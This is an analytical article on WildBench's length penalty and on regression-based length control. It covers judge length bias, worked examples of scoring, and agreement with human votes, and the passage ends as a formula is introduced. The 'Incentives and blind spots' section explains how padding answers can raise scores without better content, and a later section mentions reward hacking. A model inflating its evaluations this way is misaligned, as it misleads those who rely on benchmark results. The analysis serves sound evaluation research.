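# WildBench's length penalty and regression-based length control

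## How does WildBench score answers, and why does their length matter?

WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is a chatbot benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The tasks come from requests that real people typed to chatbots. Most have no single right answer, since a good business plan or a working script can take many forms, so nobody can mark the answers against a key. People can judge such answers, and they do so on a large scale at Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes yield a rating for each model. But human voting is slow and laborious, and the models on Chatbot Arena do not all answer the same questions. WildBench therefore uses an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares other models' answers. For comparisons, the judge also needs answers to the same tasks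 from a fixed model, called the baseline model.

An LLM judge is quick and cheap, but it may rate long answers too highly. WildBench therefore has an optional length penalty, which turns some narrow wins by much longer answers into ties. Whether the penalty is a good idea depends on how WildBench produces its scores and on what the extra text contains.

### Tasks and checklists

Lin and colleagues built WildBench from WildChat, a collection of a million logged conversations between users and chatbots. They dropped requests of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), conversations of more than five turns, near-duplicates, and anything toxic or not in English. They kept only the last conversation from each device. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers removed those that all three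 models rated easy or very easy. They drew 1,500 of the rest at random, roughly preserving WildChat's mix of task types. Human reviewers removed nonsensical tasks, leaving 1,024. The requests average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark of 805 mostly simple instructions that also relies on an LLM judge.

Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions. Lin and colleagues combined questions drafted by GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to avoid relying on a single model, and people reviewed the resulting checklists. The judge receives the checklist with the task and is instructed to use it as a guide but not to limit its evaluation to those questions.

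Length is sometimes part of the task. One user, for example, asked for a poetic, fact-filled essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit and its effects on the world economy, which also had to bring in ancient Indian history. The first item on the checklist is whether the essay is that long. A good 600-word essay fails that item, and a judge is right to mark it down. At about six characters a word, 1,200 words come to some 7,000 characters, more than twice the length of a typical WildBench answer.

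### Two ways of scoring

The simpler metric is WB-Score. GPT-4-Turbo reads one answer, writes down its strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a grade S from 1 to 10. Grades of 1 or 2 are for answers that make no sense, 5 or 6 for fair answers with errors or gaps, and 9 or 10 for perfect ones. WildBench then rescales each grade to (S − 5) × 2 and averages the results over all tasks. An 8 becomes 6, a 3 becomes −4, and a 5, which Lin and colleagues regard as borderline acceptable, becomes 0. The rescaling spreads out the models' scores without changing their order. The leaderboard evidently multiplies by a further ten, since the formula cannot give more than 10 and GPT-4o stood at 65.3 in mid-2024, equivalent to an average grade of about 8.3. A full run costs about $5 per model and takes ten minutes.

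WB-Reward, the pairwise metric, costs three to four times as much. Here the judge sees two answers to the same task, A and B, and picks one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Reward for A |
|---|---|---|
| A++ | A is much better | +1 |
| A+ | A is slightly better | +0.5 |
| A=B | the two are equally good | 0 |
| B+ | B is slightly better | −0.5 |
| B++ | B is much better | −1 |

The project's code repository, allenai's *WildBench*, and the leaderboard put the same rewards on a scale from −100 to +100. WildBench compares every tested model with three baselines of very different strength: the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, and Llama-2-70B-chat. Lin and colleagues chose three because a single baseline can give noisy and biased results. If a model's answer to one task is much better than Llama's, slightly better than Haiku's and slightly worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, its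 rewards are +1, +0.5 and −0.5, which average +0.33. Over all 1,024 tasks, and without any length penalty, GPT-4o scored 59.3 against Llama, 46.3 against Haiku and 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo. Its average of 35.7 put it at the top of the leaderboard in 2024.

Two of the judge's instructions matter for length: it must write out its analysis before it gives a verdict, and it must use the tie "sparingly". Because ties are discouraged, the judge usually has to favor one answer even when the two are about equally good, and a small irrelevant difference, such as one in length, can then decide between A+ and B+.

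GPT-4-Turbo helped select the tasks and draft the checklists, and it serves as both a baseline and a judge. Lin and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral-Large as judges and found that the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is some reassurance against favouritism, but not much against length bias, because all three judges could favour long answers.

### What length bias is, and why it is hard to isolate

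Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its length rather than its quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4, as judge, chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

In most cases, it is harder to tell whether the extra length makes an answer better. The longer of two answers to a coding request may contain error handling that the user needs, or three paragraphs of preamble. A judge that prefers the longer answer in both cases is right only in the first, but a tally of its verdicts counts both the same way. A high win rate for long answers therefore does not by itself establish a bias.

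It is also hard to show that WildBench has no length bias. Lin and colleagues call it robust to length bias, citing its leaderboard of 40 models. Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote answers of nearly the same average length (2,965 and 2,983 characters), yet they ranked 33rd and 5th. Yi-1.5-6B-Chat wrote the fourth-longest answers and came 29th. These examples rule out a judge that scores almost entirely on length, but a moderate bias is still possible. Comparing two models with equally long answers doesn't test how the judge treats a difference in length, and Yi might have ranked even lower with shorter answers.

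Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer, as a judge perceives it, into two components. "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. They measure information mass as a conditional entropy, H(Z | X) = H(X, Z) − H(X), where X stands for the instructions and Z for the answers. They compute each entropy from the covariance matrix of the texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Roughly, the value is high when the answers add a lot of variety beyond what is in the instructions. It is a fairly loose proxy for useful information, since variety in the embeddings need not be useful to the reader.

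Their first experiment varied desirability and held information mass as steady as possible. An early version of GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers, supplied the baseline and acted as judge, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50% by construction. Answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent, toxic or full of broad, unrelated detail fell well below that, while answers written to be logical rose above it. The most telling variant repeated the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and it won less than half the time. So this judge did not reward length alone, but repetition is also an obvious defect, and a judge might penalize it while still favoring answers with less obvious padding.

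In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues let the amount of information vary. They asked for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. The answers averaged 112, 373 and 488 words, respectively. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 65.8%. Then 25 people who work in technology and know language models well judged the same comparisons, with five judging each one. They chose the concise answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%.

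Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects win rates mainly through information mass. Their design doesn't fully support this, because the detailed answers had both more words and more information. The human votes are more useful. People favored the detailed answers nearly as much as the judge did, and they favored the concise ones less than the judge did. If the judge overvalued length, it should have favored the concise answers less than people did. People shared most of this judge's preference for longer answers, and the judge is closely related to the one WildBench uses.

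This doesn't settle whether people's own preference is a good guide, and Hu and colleagues think a fair test should compare answers of similar length. For AdapAlpaca, their variant of the benchmark, they had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and they compare every tested answer with a baseline answer from its own band. The detailed answers then won 55.4% of the judge's verdicts and 56.0% of the human ones, losing much of their earlier lead with both.

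### How newer judges treat length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a subtler way to lengthen answers than pasting them three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers in which one expanded on the other without adding new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call such a pair a tie. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. It ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means no overall preference for either length.

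In tests between April and June 2025, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro had large positive scores of +0.44 and +0.40, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a net difference of six pairs in 50, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was the better one. Every judge, including those that had favoured padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

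The prompt also made a difference. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude from −0.12 to +0.06, so that all five judges leaned towards the longer answer. WildBench's judge also gives a step-by-step analysis before its verdict. It is an older model and uses a checklist, so the result may not apply to it, but it is a reason not to assume that careful reasoning removes length bias.

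Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, came to a much calmer conclusion. They ran 21 judges from nine providers, including models released as late as March 2026, on MT-Bench, a benchmark that has 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts. Their measure of verbosity bias is the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. It stayed below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21:

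| Judge | Soumik: plain prompt | Soumik: step-by-step prompt | Norman and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 0.0035 |

The columns measure different things, which is why they seem to conflict, most of all in Llama's row. Soumik holds the content nearly constant and looks for any remaining preference, while Norman and colleagues use answers that also differ in quality. A judge could choose the padded answer whenever two answers are equally good and still show almost no correlation with length on MT-Bench, if most pairs there differ enough in quality for length not to matter. A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret without the same figure for human verdicts, because a good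 judge's verdicts should correlate with length as much as people's do. Norman and colleagues do not claim that verbosity bias has gone away in general. They used a single prompt template and switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of the models that have it.

The padded pairs are probably the better guide for WildBench, because its length penalty applies only to slight wins. In those cases the judge found the two answers close in quality, and that is where a bias toward padding would affect the verdict.

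A third measure avoids some of these difficulties. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that handle images as well as text, splits a dataset's answer pairs by whether the answer labeled better is the longer or the shorter one. It defines length bias as the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer, and 65% of the time when it is shorter, has a bias of 15 points. This measure doesn't penalize a judge for choosing long answers that deserve to win. But it requires labels showing which answer is better, and WildBench's tasks don't have them, so the nearest substitute is human votes.

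## What does the length penalty do to a judgment?

Lin and colleagues apply the length penalty after the judge has given its verdict, and the only other information it uses is the number of characters in each answer. For a tested model and a baseline, the procedure is:

1. If the tested model's answer is slightly better, and it is more than K characters longer than the baseline's, change the reward from +0.5 to 0.
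2. If the tested model's answer is slightly worse, and the baseline's is more than K characters longer, change the reward from −0.5 to 0.
3. Leave all other rewards alone.

The penalty never changes "much better" or "much worse" verdicts, so it moves a judgment by at most 0.5. On the leaderboard's 100-point scale, one changed verdict out of 1,024 moves a model's score against a baseline by about 0.05 points, so the penalty matters only when it changes many verdicts in the same direction.

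Users choose K on the leaderboard's web page, and setting it to infinity turns the penalty off. Lin and colleagues prefer 500 characters, roughly 80 words, because it gave the best match with human votes. They suggest a smaller K for readers who want concise answers and care less about matching the rankings on Chatbot Arena. K can therefore be used to correct the judge or to express a reader's taste. It is rather blunt for the second purpose, because even at K = 0 the penalty can only turn a shorter answer's slight loss into a tie, never into a win.

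### A worked example

Suppose the judge compares a model with one baseline on 100 tasks, and K is 500. The model has 40 slight wins, 30 of them with answers more than 500 characters longer than the baseline's. It also has 25 slight losses, and in 5 of those the baseline's answer is more than 500 characters longer than the model's.

| Verdict on the tested model | Reward | Count before penalty | Count after penalty |
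|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | +1 | 20 | 20 |
| Slightly better | +0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Tie | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Much worse | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Before the penalty, the rewards add up to 20 + 20 − 12.5 − 10 = 17.5. Because there are 100 comparisons, this total is also the score on the 100-point scale. After the penalty, the rewards add up to 20 + 5 − 10 − 10 = 5.0, so the model is still ahead of the baseline but has lost most of its lead.

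In general, the score changes by −50 × (w − l), where w is the share of all comparisons that are slight wins by an over-long answer, and l is the share that are slight losses to one. Here that is −50 × (0.30 − 0.05) = −12.5. A model can write very long answers and lose almost nothing if most of its wins are heavy. Models close to the baseline in quality are the most exposed to the penalty, because they get the most slight verdicts.

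The example also has eight times as many ties after the penalty as before, so the penalty restores many of the ties that the judge's instructions discourage. But the penalty depends on length, so when two answers are equally long, a slight preference for one still counts as a win.

### When the penalty corrects an error and when it makes one

The points in this part and the next are deductions from the rule, not experimental findings. Suppose answer A is more than K characters longer than answer B, and length bias is the judge's only fault. Whether the penalty helps depends on the verdict that an unbiased judge would have given:

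| Unbiased verdict | Actual verdict | Reward for A after penalty | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | A slightly better | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B slightly better | A slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A slightly better | A slightly better | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A slightly better | A much better | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty moves the reward 0.5 closer to the right value when bias produced A's slight win, and 0.5 further from it when A deserved the win. It therefore reduces total error only if bias produced more than half of the verdicts it overturns. That share is unknown and could differ between kinds of task.

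The G20 essay has a minimum of 1,200 words. Suppose one model writes 1,250 words and another writes 900, which makes the first essay about 2,100 characters longer. If the judge finds the first essay slightly better because it meets the minimum, the penalty turns a deserved win into a tie. The rule doesn't depend on the checklist, even when the checklist includes a length requirement.

### Incentives and blind spots

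The penalty applies either in full or not at all. At K = 500, a slight winner that is 499 characters longer keeps its full half point, and one that is 501 characters longer gets nothing. Two models with almost the same habits could therefore get noticeably different scores if many of their answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

K is also the same number of characters however long the answers are. A slight winner can be two and a half times as long as a 300-character answer and keep its win, but against a 3,000-character answer, it loses the win if it is 17% longer. A percentage threshold would treat the two cases alike, but it would also penalize a few extra words heavily when the answers are very short.

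The outcome also depends on the length of the baseline's answer. On the September 2024 leaderboard, Claude 3 Haiku's answers averaged 2,601 characters and Llama-2-70B-chat's averaged 3,138. If both baselines wrote answers of their average length, a 3,200-character answer judged slightly better than both would no longer count as a win over Haiku's, because it is 599 characters longer, but would still count as a win over Llama's.

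A developer who wants a high score can pad answers without penalty as long as they stay within K characters of the baseline's length. Padding beyond that limit can still raise the score. If it turns a slight loss into a slight win, the penalty reduces the win to a tie, which is still half a point better than the loss. If it leads the judge to rate the answer "much better", the penalty doesn't apply. The penalty discourages padding mainly when an answer would have won slightly without the padding.

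The penalty can instead raise the score of a model that writes short answers. Suppose a model's answers are always more than K characters shorter than the baseline's, and it has 30 slight wins, 50 slight losses and 20 heavy losses. Without the penalty, it scores 15 − 25 − 20 = −30. The penalty turns all 50 slight losses into ties but doesn't change the slight wins, so the score rises to 15 − 20 = −5. If the 20 heavy losses had been slight, the penalty would have raised the score from −20 to +15, putting the model ahead of the baseline even though it lost 70 of 100 comparisons.

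No real model is likely to be that consistent, but some show the same tendency. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers averaged 1,844 characters on the same leaderboard, 757 fewer than Haiku's. Some of the help the penalty gives such a model may be fair, if the judge marked its answers down only for being short. But a short answer may also lose slightly because it leaves out something the user wanted, and the penalty cancels that loss too.

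### WB-Score and WB-Elo

The penalty does not apply to WB-Score, which has no second answer to compare lengths with. If the judge grades long answers too generously, the error stays in the score. Newcomers are nevertheless most likely to use WB-Score, because the quick start in Lin and colleagues' code repository runs only that metric, and pairwise comparisons need a separate script. A database at Stanford's AIMS Lab also records WildBench results as grades from 1 to 10.

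WB-Score also feeds a third metric, WB-Elo. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rise with each win and fall with each loss, and a win over a stronger opponent counts for more. According to the WildBench team's short note *WB-Elo Computation*, the team compares the WB-Score grades of every pair of models on each of the 1,024 tasks. A gap of 3 or more counts as a virtual win for the model with the higher grade, and anything smaller is a tie. Each model starts from its Chatbot Arena rating, or from 1000 if it has none, and the virtual results then adjust that rating.

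This detour saves money. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so real comparisons at about $15 a pair would cost about $18,000, while grading each model once costs $250 in total. The WildBench paper describes WB-Elo a little differently, as a merger of WB-Reward and WB-Score, but the procedure in the note uses only WB-Score.

The three-point margin is not a length correction. It hides small differences in grade, including those that length bias causes, but a bonus of one point for length can still turn a gap of two into a win. The September 2024 leaderboard does give each model two WB-Elo ratings, labeled "Raw" and "LC", the usual abbreviation for length-controlled:

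| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw | LC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 4,277 | 1186.5 | 1166.6 | −19.9 |
| Neo-7B-Instruct-ExPO | 4,107 | 1116.0 | 1126.6 | +10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3,723 | 1236.7 | 1227.1 | −9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,648 | 1193.2 | 1173.5 | −19.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,844 | 1122.7 | 1129.2 | +6.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 1,726 | 1054.5 | 1079.2 | +24.7 |

The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 12th by its Raw rating to 18th by its LC rating. The team does not explain in the paper, in the note or on the repository's front page how it calculates the LC ratings. The note links to a script for WB-Elo, which may contain the method.

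Long answers don't always lower the LC rating. Neo-7B-Instruct-ExPO gained ten points even though its answers are among the longest on the list. But the LC ratings are closer together than the Raw ratings, spanning 215 points instead of 255. Turning some virtual wins into ties could have that effect, so the LC version may well be the length penalty applied to virtual wins. This is only a guess, because other corrections could also narrow the range.

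### What later users report

The length penalty is hard to find in later papers that use WildBench. *RLBFF* (2025), on a method of training models with feedback, reports WB-Score with GPT-4o as the judge. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares WildBench answers in pairs, but it uses its own prompt, under which the judge gives a single number from −2 to 2 and no written analysis, so its results are not quite WB-Reward, with or without a penalty.

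In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report WB-Score and a WildBench Elo rating but do not specify whether the rating is Raw or LC. They trained models on conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction, with the disliked reply as the bad example and the model's own new attempt as the good one. The WB-Score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 55.1 to 58.3, and its average answer grew by 22%, from 3,683 to 4,493 characters.

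AlpacaEval results for the same model suggest that the extra length helped. Its ordinary win rate rose by 8.7 points, but its length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often it would win with answers as long as the baseline's, rose by only 1.4 points. WB-Score has no length-controlled version, so it cannot show whether the gain on WildBench would shrink as much. Wang and colleagues also report that their 14-billion-parameter models surpass GPT-4o-mini on WildBench. This one led by 1.2 points, with answers that were 845 characters longer on average. Length doesn't fully explain the score, since another version averaged 5,333 characters and scored slightly lower, at 57.6, but the lead is narrow enough to warrant a check for length bias.

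The setup in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) allowed the penalty to be applied, because it compared answers in pairs, with GPT-4 as the only baseline. The paper uses length control for AlpacaEval and a style correction for the Arena-Hard benchmark, but lists no such step for WildBench. It considers WildBench "less susceptible to reward hacking" (high scores without the intended improvement) because people have checked its checklists. The checklists offer some protection, but the judge may look beyond them, and a padded answer can satisfy every item.

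Their training made answers much longer. After reinforcement learning, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before it answers wrote an average of 170 more words per answer across the AlpacaEval and WildBench tasks. That is about 1,000 characters, or twice the recommended K. Its WildBench score rose from −1.6 to 38.1. We can't tell from the average score how much of this gain would remain under the penalty, because that depends on how many of the new wins were slight. The penalty is less likely to change the comparison that Bhaskar and colleagues care about most, which is with a version trained without the reasoning step. That version scored 33.2, and its answers grew by nearly as much, 166 words.

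In a blind human ranking of answers to 50 WildBench tasks, the reasoning version beat the one without reasoning 62% of the time and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% of the time. The larger model's answers were very short, which helped it on some math problems but hurt it overall. If WildBench used that model as a baseline, the penalty would erase slight wins over its short answers, including some that people would have agreed with.

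## Does the penalty bring WildBench closer to human rankings?

Lin and colleagues recommend K = 500 because they found that it gave the best match with human votes. In their published results, however, the penalty barely changes that match. WildBench already ranked models much as people did, which left little room for improvement. The human votes may also favor long answers, in which case a better correction for length could reduce the match.

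### How the test works

The human ratings come from Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts up to May 20, 2024. Lin and colleagues measured how well several benchmarks' scores agree with these ratings. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the 14 models that had a score on every benchmark. These models' ratings range from 980 for Gemma-2B to 1251 for GPT-4-Turbo.

Lin and colleagues also report results for a "top" group of six models, reasoning that future models will compete with the strongest current ones. Their code repository lists the six as GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral-Large and Llama-3-8B. The group omits GPT-4o, which had the highest human rating, because it lacked an Arena-Hard score. It includes Llama-3-8B even though that model ranked 24th on WildBench's own leaderboard.

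Lin and colleagues use three measures of agreement, each of which equals 1 when agreement is perfect:

- Pearson correlation measures how close the models come to a straight line when their benchmark scores are plotted against their human ratings.
- Spearman correlation does the same with the models' ranks in place of their scores.
- Kendall correlation takes every pair of models and subtracts the share that the benchmark puts in the wrong order from the share it puts in the right order.

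### Results with and without the penalty

For WB-Reward averaged over the three baselines, the results are:

| Measure | No penalty | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, top 6 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Pearson, all 14 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Spearman, all 14 | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Kendall, all 14 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

With the penalty, one correlation with human rankings rises slightly, one falls slightly, and two stay the same. The penalty therefore contributes nothing to the 0.98 correlation that Lin and colleagues highlight in their abstract.

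The Kendall correlation of 0.912 means that WildBench puts 87 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order as the human ratings and 4 in the opposite order. Without the penalty, the four errors are Llama-3-70B above Claude 3 Opus, Qwen1.5-72B above both Mistral-Large and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-2-7B above Gemma-7B. With the penalty there are still four errors, but the Spearman correlation changes, so the ranking must be different. The penalty must therefore have corrected at least one of these pairs and reversed at least one that had been right.

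The results for the separate baselines, which Lin and colleagues also report, vary more. Each cell gives the correlation without the penalty and then with K = 500:

| Baseline | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.974 → 0.992 | 0.961 → 0.973 | 0.965 → 0.969 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.985 → 0.973 | 0.974 → 0.976 | 0.982 → 0.974 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.976 → 0.977 | 0.965 → 0.969 | 0.965 → 0.961 |

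The middle column is the best evidence for the penalty, because the correlation rises with all three baselines. The gains are small, though, and the Spearman correlation falls with two of the baselines. Among the top six, the penalty raises the correlation with GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline, lowers it with Haiku and barely changes it with Llama-2. Lin and colleagues conclude that Haiku is the best baseline for matching human ratings. That is true without the penalty, but at K = 500 Haiku has the lowest top-six correlation of the three.

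### Is K = 500 the best choice?

Lin and colleagues tried length thresholds (K) of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, as well as no penalty. They report that K = 500 gave the highest correlation with human judgments and take this as a sign that the penalty reduces length bias. They don't specify which correlation they mean, and they publish figures only for K = 500 and for no penalty. For the three-baseline average, K = 500 beats no penalty on only one published measure, the Pearson correlation over all 14 models, where the difference is 0.003.

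Even that small lead may be overstated. If several thresholds are about equally good, one will still come first by luck, and its result will look better than it would on new models. A fair test would choose K on one set of models and report the correlation on another. Lin and colleagues mention no such split, and splitting 14 models would leave few to test on.

With only six models, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.998 for a correlation of 0.984. This interval overstates the uncertainty about the penalty's effect, because both versions of the score use the same models and much of the noise cancels out. But the choice of models matters far more than the penalty does. Qwen1.5-72B, rated 1143, missed the top six by one point to Llama-3-8B. If it replaced Llama-3-8B, the top-six correlation without the penalty would drop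 from 0.984 to about 0.90, nearly five times the largest change the penalty makes to any top-six figure. Adding Qwen as a seventh model would give about 0.91.

### How other metrics compare

WildBench still compares well with other benchmarks. The next table includes Arena-Hard, which uses 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, and both versions of AlpacaEval 2. The first four columns of figures are from Lin and colleagues. The last is recalculated from their published scores, with Qwen1.5-72B in place of Llama-3-8B.

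| Metric | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 | Kendall, all 14 | Pearson, top 6 with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, no penalty | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.912 | 0.90 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.846 | 0.91 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.890 | 0.86 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.818 | 0.72 |
| AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.868 | 0.80 |
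| Average answer length | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 | – | – |

Among the top six models, both WildBench metrics stay ahead of the other metrics after the swap, although WB-Reward loses its lead over WB-Score. Across all 14 models, WB-Reward has the highest correlation on every measure, while WB-Score has a lower Pearson correlation than AlpacaEval and a lower Kendall correlation than Arena-Hard.

AlpacaEval's length control does no better than the penalty in this test. It raises the top-six Pearson correlation from 0.865 to 0.892 but lowers the Spearman correlation over all 14 models from 0.960 to 0.924. With Qwen in the top six, the top-six correlation is 0.80 for the ordinary win rate and 0.72 for the length-controlled one. The rise from 0.865 to 0.892 is therefore weak evidence for length control, because it depends on a one-point difference in Arena ratings.

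The last row shows that a judge that simply preferred models with longer answers would reach 0.554 over all 14 models, far below every real metric. Like the earlier comparison of two Llama models with equally long answers, this shows only that length does not determine the ranking. A judge with a modest bias toward longer answers could still reach 0.97, because the 14 models differ so much in quality that the bias would seldom change their order.

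Lin and colleagues also tested the checklists by removing them from the WB-Score prompt, and the Pearson correlation with human ratings over all models fell from 0.925 to 0.905. Their main table, however, gives 0.940 for WB-Score with checklists, and the published scores and ratings produce the same figure. They don't explain this difference of 0.015, which is nearly as large as the 0.020 drop they attribute to removing the checklists. Perhaps they ran the two tests on different models or with different judge outputs. The experiment measures agreement with human ratings, not length bias, so it can't show whether checklists make a judge less likely to reward padding.

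### Do human voters also favor long answers?

So far, the test has treated human ratings as the right answer. In August 2024, the group that ran Chatbot Arena examined how far those ratings depend on style, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* Arena calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and predicts the outcome of a vote from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS added terms for style:

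P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and z lists the differences in style between their answers. The coefficients γ show how much each difference matters. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting the strengths and coefficients together, an adjustment called style control, in principle separates a model's strength from the advantage it gets from its style.

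The length difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which is then put on a standard scale. Dividing by the total makes the measure relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Both gaps are 20 tokens, and WildBench's penalty would treat them alike.

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and their answers are formatted alike, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out of the regression, with the coefficient for lists rising to 0.111, because long answers also tend to contain more formatting.

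Many models changed rank. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th overall and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, the category closest to the one Lin and colleagues used, controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and GPT-4-Turbo from 9th to 7th, though sharing a rank doesn't mean that their ratings became equal. Both models are in WildBench's top six, and changes of this size could easily affect a correlation over six models.

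### Why better correction can mean less agreement

Suppose model A writes long answers of quality 60 and model B writes short answers of quality 62. If voters add 5 points for length, they will rate A at 65 and B at 62. A judge with the same bias will agree with them. Without that bias, the judge will correctly prefer B, but it will agree less with the voters.

The correlation test can therefore show only whether the judge favors length more than the voters do. If the judge does, a moderate penalty will improve the match. If both favor length equally, any penalty will make the match worse, even if the resulting ranking is fair. The K that best matches the votes leaves the judge favoring length about as much as the voters do. In an experiment, Hu and colleagues found that people shared most of a GPT-4-Turbo judge's preference for detailed answers. If the same is true of WildBench's judge and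 Arena's voters, it would help explain why the penalty changes so little.

Someone who repeated the test today might use style-controlled ratings instead of ordinary ones without noticing. Style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues' *RSI Arena* (2026). One exception is the search leaderboard, where Arena made ordinary ratings the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Arena publishes both versions for text, so a researcher could compare WildBench, with and without the penalty, against each. If the penalty removes real bias, it should improve agreement with the style-controlled ratings more than with the ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues could not have run this check in June 2024, because LMSYS introduced style control two months later.

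Style-controlled ratings are also an imperfect standard. LMSYS notes that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can then attribute part of a model's real merit to style.

A recent study by Huang and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from that of better content. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and people then voted between the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. In a second round, the agents trained their chatbots further using the earlier votes. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. Style control should have removed the benefit of length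 itself, so most of the rise may come from better content, which a 61-token answer has little room for. Style control may also work poorly for such large differences in length. The estimated length coefficient was unstable, rising from 0.169 in the first round, where the confidence interval included zero, to 0.394 in the second.

WildBench's results had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of the first-round chatbots. This single figure doesn't compare results with and without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether the penalty brings WildBench closer to human rankings.

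In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Adjusting for length, formatting and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. But when they compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They point out that length may reflect how complete an answer is, so controlling for it can discard useful information. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

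## How does regression control differ from the penalty?

With WildBench's penalty, people decide in advance to distrust slight wins by much longer answers. A regression instead uses the verdicts to estimate how much length sways the judge, then removes that effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

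### The formula

AlpacaEval's baseline is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a GPT-4 Turbo model, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions. To separate out the effect of length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

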